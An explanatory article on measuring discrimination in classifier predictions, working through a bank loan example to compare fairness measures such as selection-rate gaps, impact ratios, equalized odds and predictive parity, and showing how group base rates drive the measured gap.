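# Measuring discrimination in a classifier's predictions, and how the measure depends on base rates

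## What does it mean to measure discrimination in a classifier's predictions?

A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past records, that assigns each case to one of a small number of classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, credit history and employment status and return either "accept" or "refuse". Employers also use classifiers to screen job applications, and universities use them in admissions. In the simplest version, measuring discrimination in a classifier's predictions means comparing how often members of two groups get the favourable answer.

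A classifier learns from labels, the classes that somebody recorded for past cases, such as whether an applicant was creditworthy. A learning algorithm looks for a rule that recovers the labels from the rest of each record (the inputs), and the bank then applies the rule to new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet. The recorded labels can be unreliable. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau that marks a match between a candidate and a job as successful whenever the company hired the candidate. If companies have favoured white men for board positions, the labels reflect that preference, and a classifier that learns from them will repeat it.

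A comparison between groups also needs one class to be better to receive than the other, as getting a loan is better than being refused one. If neither outcome is better for the person concerned, neither group can be treated worse, as Žliobaitė (2015) points out in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*. The better class is called the favourable outcome. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that decisions should not depend on. Computer scientists mostly take the list of protected attributes from the law. According to Žliobaitė's summary, European Union directives cover race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality.

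### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination, and the difference matters for classifiers. The European Union's directive on racial equality (Better Regulation, *Article 2 Concept of discrimination*, 2000) defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. A landlord who turns away tenants from a minority discriminates directly. Žliobaitė's example of indirect discrimination is a club that accepts only a driver's licence as proof of identity. The rule doesn't mention disability, but it disadvantages people with severely impaired sight, who cannot hold a licence.

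Direct discrimination by a classifier is fairly easy to check for. Žliobaitė describes a "twin test", which checks whether two people who are identical except for the protected attribute get the same prediction. A classifier that doesn't take the attribute as an input always passes, because the twins' inputs are identical. A simple remedy for direct discrimination is therefore to delete the column for sex or race before training.

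It often fails, because other inputs stand in for the missing one. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, give an illustrative case from New York. In the city as a whole, 25% of people are in the bad credit class, compared with 95% in the neighbourhood with ZIP code 10451. The bank's records have no column for race, so a rule that refuses credit to people from 10451 looks neutral. But census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Of every 100 residents, then, 80 are black and 95 are in the bad class. Even if all five residents outside the bad class are black, the other 75 black residents are in it. That is 94% of the black residents, about 3.7 times the rate for the city. This arithmetic assumes that the census share also holds among the people in the bank's records. Using such a rule is called redlining, after lenders who refused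 loans to whole neighbourhoods.

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the protected attribute on real data. They trained a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of simple questions about the inputs, once with the attribute and once without it. On US census records, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the rate of favourable predictions was 16.48 percentage points higher for men than for women with sex among the inputs, and 16.65 points higher without it. That the deletion did not narrow the gap is less surprising given that the other inputs include marital status and a field with the values "husband" and "wife". On Dutch census records, where the task was to predict who has a prestigious occupation, the deletion cut the gap from 34.91 points to 17.92. On two further datasets, covering German credit applicants and crime in US communities,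 the gap shrank by about two points.

These results are for one type of classifier, and the German dataset has only 1,000 records, so a two-point change there could easily be noise. But the difference between the results for the two censuses is large enough to take seriously. How much of a gap remains depends on how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute, and nobody can know that without looking at the data.

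One could go further and delete every input that correlates with the protected attribute. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, warn that this might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data, since income, occupation and address all tend to correlate with some protected attribute. A more basic problem is that an auditor can't compare men with women without knowing who is a man and who is a woman. A bank that discards this information will still have whatever gap it had before, but will no longer be able to measure it. Žliobaitė argues that the attribute should stay available while developers build and check a classifier, but that the finished classifier should not use it to make decisions.

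### A loan example

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Each has a label, creditworthy or not, and a prediction, accept or refuse. Accepted applicants are true positives if they are labeled creditworthy and false positives if they are not. Refused applicants are false negatives if they are labeled creditworthy and true negatives if they are not. If the labels are right, the bank should have accepted the false negatives.

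| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| **Label: creditworthy** | **300** | **120** |
| Accepted (true positives) | 240 | 96 |
| Refused (false negatives) | 60 | 24 |
| **Label: not creditworthy** | **300** | **280** |
| Accepted (false positives) | 30 | 28 |
| Refused (true negatives) | 270 | 252 |
| **All accepted** | **270** | **124** |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is the favourable one. In group A that is 300 of 600, or 50%. In group B it is 120 of 400, or 30%. Subtracting one from the other gives the data gap:

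data gap = base rate of A − base rate of B = 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points

A group's selection rate is the share of its members to whom the classifier gives the favourable prediction, whatever their label. For group A the classifier accepts 240 + 30 = 270 people out of 600, or 45%. For group B it accepts 96 + 28 = 124 out of 400, or 31%. The difference is the prediction gap:

prediction gap = selection rate of A − selection rate of B = 45% − 31% = 14 percentage points

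Researchers often write the two gaps as 0.20 and 0.14. Both can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that group B does better.

Two more rates describe the classifier's accuracy within each group. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label whom the classifier accepts. It is 80% in both groups (240 of 300 in group A and 96 of 120 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable label whom the classifier accepts. It is 10% in both groups (30 of 300 in A and 28 of 280 in B). By this standard the classifier treats the groups alike, even though the prediction gap is 14 points. In either group, a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of a loan and an applicant who is not creditworthy has a 10% chance.

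The data gap and the prediction gap are easy to confuse, partly because the literature calls both "discrimination". Kamiran and Calders define them separately, with nearly identical formulas, but the data gap is computed from the labels in a dataset and the prediction gap from a classifier's predictions. A bank can therefore measure the data gap in its past loan records without a classifier. Once it has a classifier, it can measure the prediction gap for new applicants without labels, years before it knows who repays.

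If the classifier is perfect, the two gaps are equal because every prediction matches the label. If it makes mistakes, the prediction gap can be smaller than the data gap, as in the loan example, or larger. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four people. One of two women and one of two men have the favourable label, so the data gap is zero. The classifier accepts people with a high performance score, and only the woman with the favourable label has one. It therefore accepts half the women and none of the men, a prediction gap of 50 percentage points. Such a small example can't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that we can't infer one gap from the other without knowing what mistakes the classifier makes.

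### Early history

Economists and lawyers had studied gaps of this kind in lending and hiring for decades before computer scientists did. The computing literature starts with *Discrimination-aware data mining*, by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008). Data mining is the automatic search for patterns in large sets of records, and they applied it to records of past decisions. They looked for rules, such as "applicants of this kind in this city get bad credit", that put a disproportionate burden on a protected group. They also showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when background knowledge, such as a census, can link the remaining attributes to the group. A year later, in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), they defined a family of measures on a contingency table, a table of counts much like the bank's.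 They applied these measures both to past decisions and to classifiers that had learned from them.

In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer tried to modify naive Bayes, a simple and popular method that works from the frequencies of each input in each class, so that its predictions would be independent of a protected attribute. Independence here means equal selection rates, or a prediction gap of zero. They reasoned that the labels themselves might come from a biased process, which would make accuracy on those labels a doubtful goal.

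Žliobaitė calls the two lines of work discrimination discovery and discrimination prevention. Both need a measure but use it differently. An investigator computes a number and then looks for what explains it. A developer who wants to prevent discrimination gives the number to an algorithm as a target or a limit. An investigator might notice a flaw in the measure and allow for it, but the algorithm tries to meet the target or limit regardless, so the flaw affects the finished classifier.

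### The legal weight of a gap

A prediction gap of 14 points is calculated from counts, and it does not show that the bank broke the law or that anyone there meant to disadvantage group B. Ruggieri and colleagues similarly caution that a rule they extract may mention a protected group without necessarily being evidence of discriminatory actions. By their definition, indirect discrimination can occur with or without intent. Žliobaitė's definition of a fair model allows differences between groups as large as non-protected characteristics justify, but leaves open what counts as a justification and therefore how much of a measured gap is discrimination.

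A small gap doesn't rule out discrimination by the bank either, because a single number for a whole population can mask discrimination against a smaller group. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of a lender whose records show no difference between men and women overall, while older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan.

In the EU, national courts or other competent bodies decide whether discrimination can be inferred from the facts, according to a recital to the racial equality directive quoted in Brightmine's *EU Race Discrimination Directive*. The recital adds that national rules may allow statistical evidence. A gap between groups in a classifier's predictions can therefore help to prove a case, but someone still has to argue that it shows discrimination.

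In the United States, the standing of such evidence in lending changed in 2026. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. Under such a test, usually called disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its results. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the regulation, removed the test. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency would no longer use disparate impact under the Act. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the change on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026)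 reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The change affected only the legal use a regulator could make of the bank's table, whose figures would have been the same before and after April.

This leaves the bank with three questions. The first is whether it should measure discrimination as the difference between selection rates. Kamiran and Calders chose the difference because it has a clear meaning and because standard tests for comparing two proportions rely on it, but they concede that similar arguments support a ratio, and a comparison of true positive rates would find no gap here. The second is how much of the difference comes from the data, given that the groups' rates of positive labels already differed by 20 points and the classifier errs at the same rates in both groups. The third is how large a difference is too large. If the bank decides to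 tolerate 5 points, it should be able to explain why it chose 5, and whether it would allow the same 5 points if the two groups had identical base rates.

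## Which measures compare groups, and what does each one count?

The bank first asked whether to measure discrimination as a difference between selection rates, which is one of many options. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) count more than twenty notions of fairness from just a few years of research. Most of the measures in common use can be calculated from the loan table's eight counts of true and false positives and negatives. They differ in which people they include and in whether they subtract one group's rate from the other's or divide one rate by the other.

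### Measures that need only predictions

The prediction gap compares the acceptance rates of all applicants in group A and all applicants in group B, regardless of their labels. For the bank, the gap is 14 percentage points. If the bank had accepted group B at group A's rate, 56 more of B's 400 applicants would have a loan.

The impact ratio divides the two selection rates instead of subtracting them:

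impact ratio = selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A = 0.31 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.69

An applicant from group B is 69% as likely to get a loan as one from group A. Žliobaitė links this ratio to the "80% rule", a benchmark in US courts under which a ratio below 0.8 counts against the decision-maker. The bank would have to accept 20 more people from group B to reach 0.8. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the rule is one-sided, so it sets no limit on how far B's rate may exceed A's. A ratio also distinguishes between cases that have the same difference. Selection rates of 19% and 5% are 14 points apart, as the bank's are, but their ratio is 0.26 rather than 0.69.

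Ratios change when one counts refusals instead of acceptances. The bank refuses 69% of group B and 55% of group A, a ratio of 1.25. "A quarter more likely to be refused" sounds milder than "31% less likely to be accepted", although both describe the same 1,000 decisions. Early work in computing mostly counted refusals. The formulas in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), for instance, define "selection lift" as the share of the protected group refused a benefit, divided by the share of everyone else refused it. Žliobaitė treats selection lift and the impact ratio as the same measure, so anyone comparing papers has to check which outcome each paper counts. The prediction gap is 14 points whichever outcome is counted, though its sign changes.

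Elift, short for "extended lift", divides a group's selection rate by the rate for all applicants. The bank accepts 394 of 1,000 people, or 39.4%, so group B's elift is 0.31 ÷ 0.394 ≈ 0.79. This is closer to 1 than the impact ratio because the pool includes group B itself. If B made up 90% of the applicants and the two groups' selection rates stayed the same, its elift would be 0.96. The formula in Žliobaitė's survey uses the advantaged group's rate as the numerator, which would give 1.14, but the survey's list of extreme values only makes sense with the protected group's rate.

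The odds ratio compares the groups' odds, the number of people accepted for each person refused. The odds are 270 ÷ 330 ≈ 0.82 in group A and 124 ÷ 276 ≈ 0.45 in group B.

odds ratio = odds of A ÷ odds of B ≈ 1.82

Counting refusals instead of loans gives the reciprocal of the odds ratio. The odds ratio is also convenient for statisticians because logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, produces it directly. But readers can easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. Here the odds ratio is 1.82, while applicants from group A are 1.45 times as likely to get a loan as those from group B, so a reader who confuses the two will think the disparity much larger than it is.

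Mutual information measures how much an applicant's group tells us about the decision:

mutual information = H(decision) − H(decision, given the group)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The uncertainty about the bank's decision is 0.967 bits for someone who doesn't know the applicant's group and 0.953 bits, on average, for someone who does, a difference of 0.014 bits. Dividing this difference by the square root of H(decision) × H(group) puts the measure on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank scores 0.015. It is hard to explain to a loan applicant what that score means. The measure also has no sign, so the score would be the same if group B were the favoured one. This is one of Žliobaitė's reasons for advising against it.

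The last measure of this kind is the area under the curve, or AUC, which researchers have used when a model returns a number such as an interest rate. Pick one applicant at random from each group. The AUC is the probability that the one from group A gets the better result, with a tie counting as half. When the result is only "accept" or "refuse", A's applicant does better if the bank accepts A's and refuses B's, and there is a tie if it treats both the same way. Writing q for a group's selection rate:

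AUC = q(A) × [1 − q(B)] + ½ × [q(A) × q(B) + (1 − q(A)) × (1 − q(B))]

The products cancel, leaving ½ + ½ × [q(A) − q(B)], where q(A) − q(B) is the prediction gap. For the bank, that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57. With yes-or-no decisions, the AUC is therefore the prediction gap on another scale. "AUC" more often refers to a different quantity, which the textbook chapter *Classification* defines as the probability that a score ranks a random person with the positive label above a random person with the negative label. That quantity measures how accurately the score ranks people and doesn't compare groups.

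### Measures that also need labels

None of the numbers so far depends on whether the bank's decisions were right. If the bank has labels that record each person's actual outcome, it can compare the groups using only people who had the same outcome.

Hardt and colleagues introduced two measures that do this. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if the true positive rate is the same in both groups. In their lending example, people who pay back their loans must have had the same chance of getting one in both groups. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rate to be the same. Other researchers use this second condition alone, calling it predictive equality. The bank's classifier satisfies all three measures, since its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10% in both groups. To express equalized odds as one number, Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute difference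 between the groups' true positive rates to the absolute difference between their false positive rates. The result can range from 0 to 2, and is 0 for the bank.

Accuracy equality compares the share of each group's predictions that match the label. In group A that is (240 + 270) ÷ 600 = 85%, and in group B it is (96 + 252) ÷ 400 = 87%. Group B's accuracy is slightly higher because the classifier correctly identifies 90% of people who are not creditworthy but only 80% of those who are, and a larger share of group B is not creditworthy. As Verma and Rubin note, this measure assumes that a correct refusal is as desirable as a correct acceptance. A lender might agree, but the measure suits applicants poorly, since a group could have very high accuracy while getting hardly any loans.

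Predictive values run in the opposite direction. They start from the people with a given prediction and look at how many have the matching label. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted applicants who are creditworthy:

positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

The positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. It is 240 ÷ 270 ≈ 0.89 in group A and 96 ÷ 124 ≈ 0.77 in group B. Positive predictive parity requires these values to be equal, but at this bank they differ by 11.5 percentage points. The negative predictive value is the share of refused applicants who are not creditworthy, which is 82% in group A and 91% in group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "predictive parity" to mean only equal positive predictive values, while *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide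 to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) also includes equal negative predictive values.

Two less common measures compare the balance of errors in each group. Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which is 60 ÷ 30 = 2 in group A and 24 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.86 in group B. The classifier's mistakes are therefore mostly wrongful refusals in group A and slightly more often wrongful acceptances in group B. Balanced residuals, a criterion in Žliobaitė's survey, compares how far each group's selection rate falls short of its base rate. Group A's is 5 points short and group B's is 1 point over. Subtracting A's shortfall from B's gives −0.01 − 0.05 = −0.06, which equals the prediction gap minus the data gap (0.14 − 0.20). Žliobaitė warns that a classifier that perfectly reproduces discriminatory labels would score zero.

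| Measure | The bank's value | No discrimination | Range | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | 0.14 | 0 | −1 to 1 | No |
| Impact ratio | 0.69 | 1 | 0 to ∞ | No |
| Elift of group B | 0.79 | 1 | 0 to 1 ÷ B's share of applicants (here 2.5) | No |
| Odds ratio | 1.82 | 1 | 0 to ∞ | No |
| Mutual information (normalised) | 0.015 | 0 | 0 to 1 | No |
| AUC between groups | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | No |
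| Equal opportunity (true positive rates) | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Predictive equality (false positive rates) | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Equalized odds (sum of both differences) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | Yes |
| Accuracy equality | −0.02 | 0 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Positive predictive parity | 0.115 | 0 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Negative predictive parity | −0.095 | 0 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Treatment equality (A's ratio ÷ B's) | 2.33 | 1 | 0 to ∞ | Yes |
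| Balanced residuals | −0.06 | 0 | −2 to 2 | Yes |

Each difference between rates in the table is group A's rate minus group B's. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, take the protected group's rate first, which reverses every sign. They also point out that some measures can be undefined. For example, a group has no positive predictive value if the classifier accepts nobody from it.

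### Passing one measure and failing another

The bank's classifier satisfies equalized odds perfectly but fails the 80% rule. Both results are correct because the two measures calculate acceptance rates over different sets of applicants. The impact ratio, which the 80% rule tests, compares the share of all applicants accepted in each group. Equalized odds compares the share accepted among creditworthy applicants and, separately, among those who are not creditworthy. The bank accepts the same share of creditworthy applicants from both groups, and the same is true of those who are not creditworthy. But creditworthy applicants, who have an 80% chance of a loan, make up half of group A and only 30% of group B, so group B gets far fewer loans per applicant.

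Verma and Rubin found a similar split with a real classifier. They trained a logistic regression on the records of 1,000 German credit applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women (the data contain no single women). The model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, which they counted as a failure of statistical parity. The true positive rate was 86% for both groups. Among people with bad recorded credit, the model predicted good credit for 70% of the men and 55% of the women, so it failed equalized odds. The positive predictive values were 73% for men and 74% for women, close enough to satisfy predictive parity.

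Some of these verdicts depend on judgment. Verma and Rubin treat a three-point difference in accuracy as minor and a six-point difference in selection rates as a failure, without giving a threshold. The classifier would have passed the 80% rule, since the ratio of its selection rates was 0.93.

### The case for each family

Researchers sort most of these measures into three families. Independence means that the prediction is statistically unrelated to the group, which for yes-or-no decisions is statistical parity. Separation means that the prediction is unrelated to the group among people with the same label, as equalized odds requires. Sufficiency means that the label is unrelated to the group among people with the same prediction, which requires both predictive values to be equal across groups. Accuracy equality doesn't really belong in any of the three, though Brzezinski and colleagues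 put it under independence despite its need for labels.

Separation and independence are the more popular families. Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from 2023 and early 2024 that measured a model's fairness. They found equal opportunity in 11, statistical parity in 10, equalized odds in 8 and predictive parity in 3 or 4 (their count doesn't match their list of references).

Statistical parity has the practical advantage of requiring no labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason. In their hypothetical example, a bank that wants to predict who will repay a mortgage on time may have to wait ten years to find out who did. Statistical parity also suits cases where labels exist but are unreliable, such as the employment bureau's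 records of successful matches. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

Hardt and colleagues have two objections to requiring equal selection rates. The first is that the requirement ignores whom the classifier accepts within each group. Suppose the bank leaves its decisions on group A alone and picks 180 people from group B by lottery. Both selection rates are then 45%, so the prediction gap is zero and the impact ratio is 1. On average, though, only 54 of the 180 would be creditworthy, and a creditworthy applicant in group B would have a 45% chance of a loan, compared with 80% in group A. This can happen without malice, because a classifier with little training data on group B might choose almost as badly as the lottery. The second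 objection is that a perfect classifier would fail the requirement, since its prediction gap would equal the data gap of 20 points.

The first objection seems decisive against using statistical parity alone. The second depends on how accurate the labels are. It assumes that "creditworthy" in the bank's records means that a person would repay. If the label instead reflects a loan officer's favorable impression, a classifier that matches the labels perfectly isn't worth protecting.

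A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, and a classifier that is accurate only for the majority does not, which gives the developer a reason to collect better data on everyone else. But anyone who uses the measure accepts the labels as a fair account of who deserves what. A classifier can also satisfy it while predicting poorly. In a mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, the bank shortlists 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies both equalized odds and statistical parity, even though the selection is no better than random.

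Predictive parity appeals most to the people who use the predictions. A loan officer wants an "accept" prediction to be equally reliable for both groups, but at this bank 11% of accepted applicants in group A are not creditworthy, compared with 23% in group B. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), predictive policing calls this measure the "hit rate", and online advertising calls it the "click-through rate".

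The best-known dispute over which of the two families of measures to use concerned COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A positive prediction here means high risk, so it is the unfavourable one. The news organisation ProPublica compared error rates and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings on records from Broward County, Florida, for the cutoff that ProPublica had used. Both could hold because ProPublica's figure counted only defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's counted everyone rated high risk. When base rates differ, a classifier that makes errors generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable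 ratings across groups.

If the bank's labels record actual repayment, equalized odds is the better test of how it treats individual applicants. However, the bank observes repayment only by people to whom it lent money. It can therefore calculate positive predictive values from its own records, but to calculate true and false positive rates it has to guess whether the people it refused would have repaid.

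### More than two groups

These measures assume two groups, but most protected attributes have more than two values. Suppose group B consists of two ethnic groups: B1, with 108 of 300 applicants accepted (36%), and B2, with 16 of 100 accepted (16%). The bank's overall figures are unchanged, so the prediction gap between A and B as a whole is still 14 points.

Žliobaitė describes three ways to compare several groups:

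- Comparing every pair gives gaps of 9 points (A and B1), 20 points (B1 and B2) and 29 points (A and B2). With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs.
- Comparing each group with everyone else takes k comparisons. B2's selection rate is 26 points below that of all other applicants.
- Comparing each group with the advantaged one takes k − 1 comparisons, and gives 9 and 29 points.

A fourth option is to compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate, as one definition in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) does. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) takes the largest of these gaps. For the bank, the largest gap is group B2's, at 23.4 percentage points.

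The bank then has to turn several numbers into one. After conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest, and mentions a sum weighted by group size as the alternative. With weighting, a small group hardly affects the result. If the bank compares each group with everyone else and weights the gaps by size, it gets about 12.5 points, which is lower than the original 14 even though B2 applicants have only a 16% chance of a loan. The maximum isn't weighted by size, so a large gap for a small group still shows. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the maximum difference when it extends its results beyond two groups, and *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes the equivalent for ratios, the lowest group's rate divided by the highest. For the bank that is 0.16 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.36.

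*Towards Fairness and Privacy* (2024) connects minimising the maximum gap with the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The connection is limited, because a smaller gap doesn't always help the worst-off group. The bank could close the gap entirely by cutting every group's selection rate to 16%, which would do nothing for B2.

Combining attributes multiplies the groups further. *Classification* notes that one can always merge several attributes into one, with a value for each combination, but that this formal step does not address the distinctive disadvantages that people in several protected categories may face. Merging also leaves fewer people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups and 780 pairs, and the bank's 1,000 applicants would leave an average of 25 people in each group. With groups that small, the largest of the 780 gaps will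 be wide even if the classifier treats everyone alike. The bank's software may not show how uncertain the gaps are. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), two toolkits that summarise disparities across many groups, Microsoft's Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT, gave no estimate of the uncertainty in those disparities.

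## How do the groups' base rates enter the measured gap?

The bank's classifier has the same error rates in both groups, but it accepts 45% of group A and 31% of group B. This difference can therefore come only from the base rates, which are 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

To see how, split each group's acceptances by label. Half of group A is creditworthy and the classifier accepts 80% of that half, so 40% of the group gets a loan this way. It also accepts 10% of the other half, which is another 5% of the group. The same sum works for any group and any classifier:

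selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For group B it gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. Now subtract B's selection rate from A's. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), A gains TPR × data gap from its extra creditworthy members. It also loses FPR × data gap, because it has correspondingly fewer members who are not creditworthy. That leaves:

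prediction gap = (TPR − FPR) × data gap = 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14

In *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, McNamara (2019) proves this formula and uses the multiplier, TPR − FPR, as a measure of accuracy. A perfect classifier has a multiplier of 1, so it reproduces the whole data gap of 20 points. A lottery accepts creditworthy and other applicants equally often, so its multiplier is 0 and it has no gap. A useful but imperfect classifier has a multiplier between 0 and 1, so if it satisfies equalized odds, its prediction gap is smaller than the data gap but not zero. The prediction gap can exceed the data gap only when the groups' error rates differ.

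As a result, a better classifier has a larger gap. Suppose the bank buys better credit data and now accepts 90% of creditworthy applicants and 5% of the others, in both groups. The multiplier rises to 0.85 and the prediction gap to 17 points. Creditworthy people in group B are better off, since 108 of them get a loan instead of 96. But the impact ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.64, and someone who looked only at selection rates would conclude that the bank was discriminating more.

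The gap also changes when the applicants change but the classifier stays the same. In the table, only group B's base rate varies, while group A's stays at 50% and the error rates stay at the bank's values.

| Base rate of B | Data gap (points) | Prediction gap (points) | Impact ratio | Positive predictive value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 89% |
| 40% | 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 84% |
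| 30% | 20 | 14 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 20% | 30 | 21 | 0.53 | 67% |
| 10% | 40 | 28 | 0.38 | 47% |

A bank could run this classifier in two towns and find no gap in one and a 28-point gap in the other, even though a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of getting a loan in both.

Real classifiers rarely have exactly equal error rates across groups, so McNamara also calculates how much the gap can vary when the rates are only roughly equal. If each group's TPR and FPR are within 5% of the overall rates (76% to 84% and 9.5% to 10.5% for the bank), the prediction gap must be between 10.2 and 17.8 points, which is a wide range for such small differences in error rates.

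McNamara's experiment with the Broward County records, where a positive prediction is again unfavourable, illustrates the formula for a weak model. A logistic regression gave African-American defendants an average risk of reoffending of 55.2% and everyone else 40.7%, close to the observed rates of 54.1% and 39.9%. But the groups' averages also differed among people who did not reoffend (47.8% and 36.2%) and among those who did (61.5% and 47.4%). The formula works for average scores as well as for yes-or-no decisions, and reoffenders scored on average only 14.3 points higher than non-reoffenders. With equalized odds, a model that weak would have had a gap between the groups of about 2 points (0.143 times the 14.2-point difference in observed rates), but the actual gap was 14.5 points.

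### What equal selection rates would require

Suppose the bank wants to accept 45% of group B, as it does of group A. It then has to accept 180 people, but group B has only 120 creditworthy applicants. Even if the bank accepts all of them, it has to accept 60 of the other 280, so its false positive rate is at least 21.4%. If it continues to miss a fifth of the creditworthy applicants, it has to accept 84 of the 280, or 30%.

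The bank could instead lower group A's selection rate to 31%, or 186 people. It would then refuse loans to at least 114 of the 300 creditworthy applicants in group A, however well it chose. Either way, the error rates become unequal and accuracy usually falls.

In January 2026, Bargh and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a general analysis. They fix a selection rate and ask which pairs of error rates produce it. Rearranging the identity gives a straight line for each group, on a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side:

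TPR = selection rate ÷ base rate − (1 ÷ base rate − 1) × FPR

The line is steeper for the group with the lower base rate. At a selection rate of 45%, the bank's two lines have slopes of −1 and −2.33, and they cross only where TPR and FPR are both 45%. Lines for groups with different base rates always cross where TPR and FPR both equal the shared selection rate. So if base rates differ and a classifier satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, it is no better than a lottery at distinguishing positives from negatives. With equal base rates the two lines coincide, so a classifier can satisfy both criteria and still do better than a lottery.

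Their mortgage example has 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, the bank shortlists 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. The bank can reach parity by shortlisting 30% of each group and keeping the TPR at 70%, but then the FPR is 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones. Or it can shortlist 35% of each group and keep the FPR at 30%, but then the TPR is 45% for experienced workers and 80% for young ones. Both options make the classifier more lenient towards the group with the lower base rate, which is the general pattern when a classifier ranks people equally well in both groups.

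The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing profiling that compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. This is another form of statistical parity (the bank's group B makes up 40% of applicants and 31% of borrowers). Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors look for a difference in base rates before relying on the comparison. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because auditors often use statistical parity when they have no labels, and without labels they would have to estimate the base rates from some other source.

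### Adding predictive values

The positive predictive value (PPV) is tied to the base rate too. Chouldechova expressed the connection as an identity, which follows from the definitions. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives. The true positives make up TPR × base rate of the group, and the false positives make up FPR × (1 − base rate). Solving for the false positive rate gives:

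FPR = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses, so 1 − FNR is the same as TPR. The identity holds for both of the bank's groups:

group A: 1.000 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10

group B: 0.429 × 0.292 × 0.8 = 0.10

Group B's lower base rate makes its first factor less than half of group A's. With equal error rates, group B's second factor must be larger to compensate, so its accepted applicants are less reliable. To make them as reliable as those in group A without refusing more creditworthy people, the bank would have to cut group B's false positive rate to 4.3%, or 12 false positives instead of 28. Group B's selection rate would then be 27%, and the prediction gap would grow from 14 points to 18.

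The two identities together determine which criteria are compatible when base rates differ. The examples in the table use the bank's base rates.

| Criteria | Can they hold together? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds and equal selection rates | Only if TPR = FPR | A lottery that accepts 45% of everyone |
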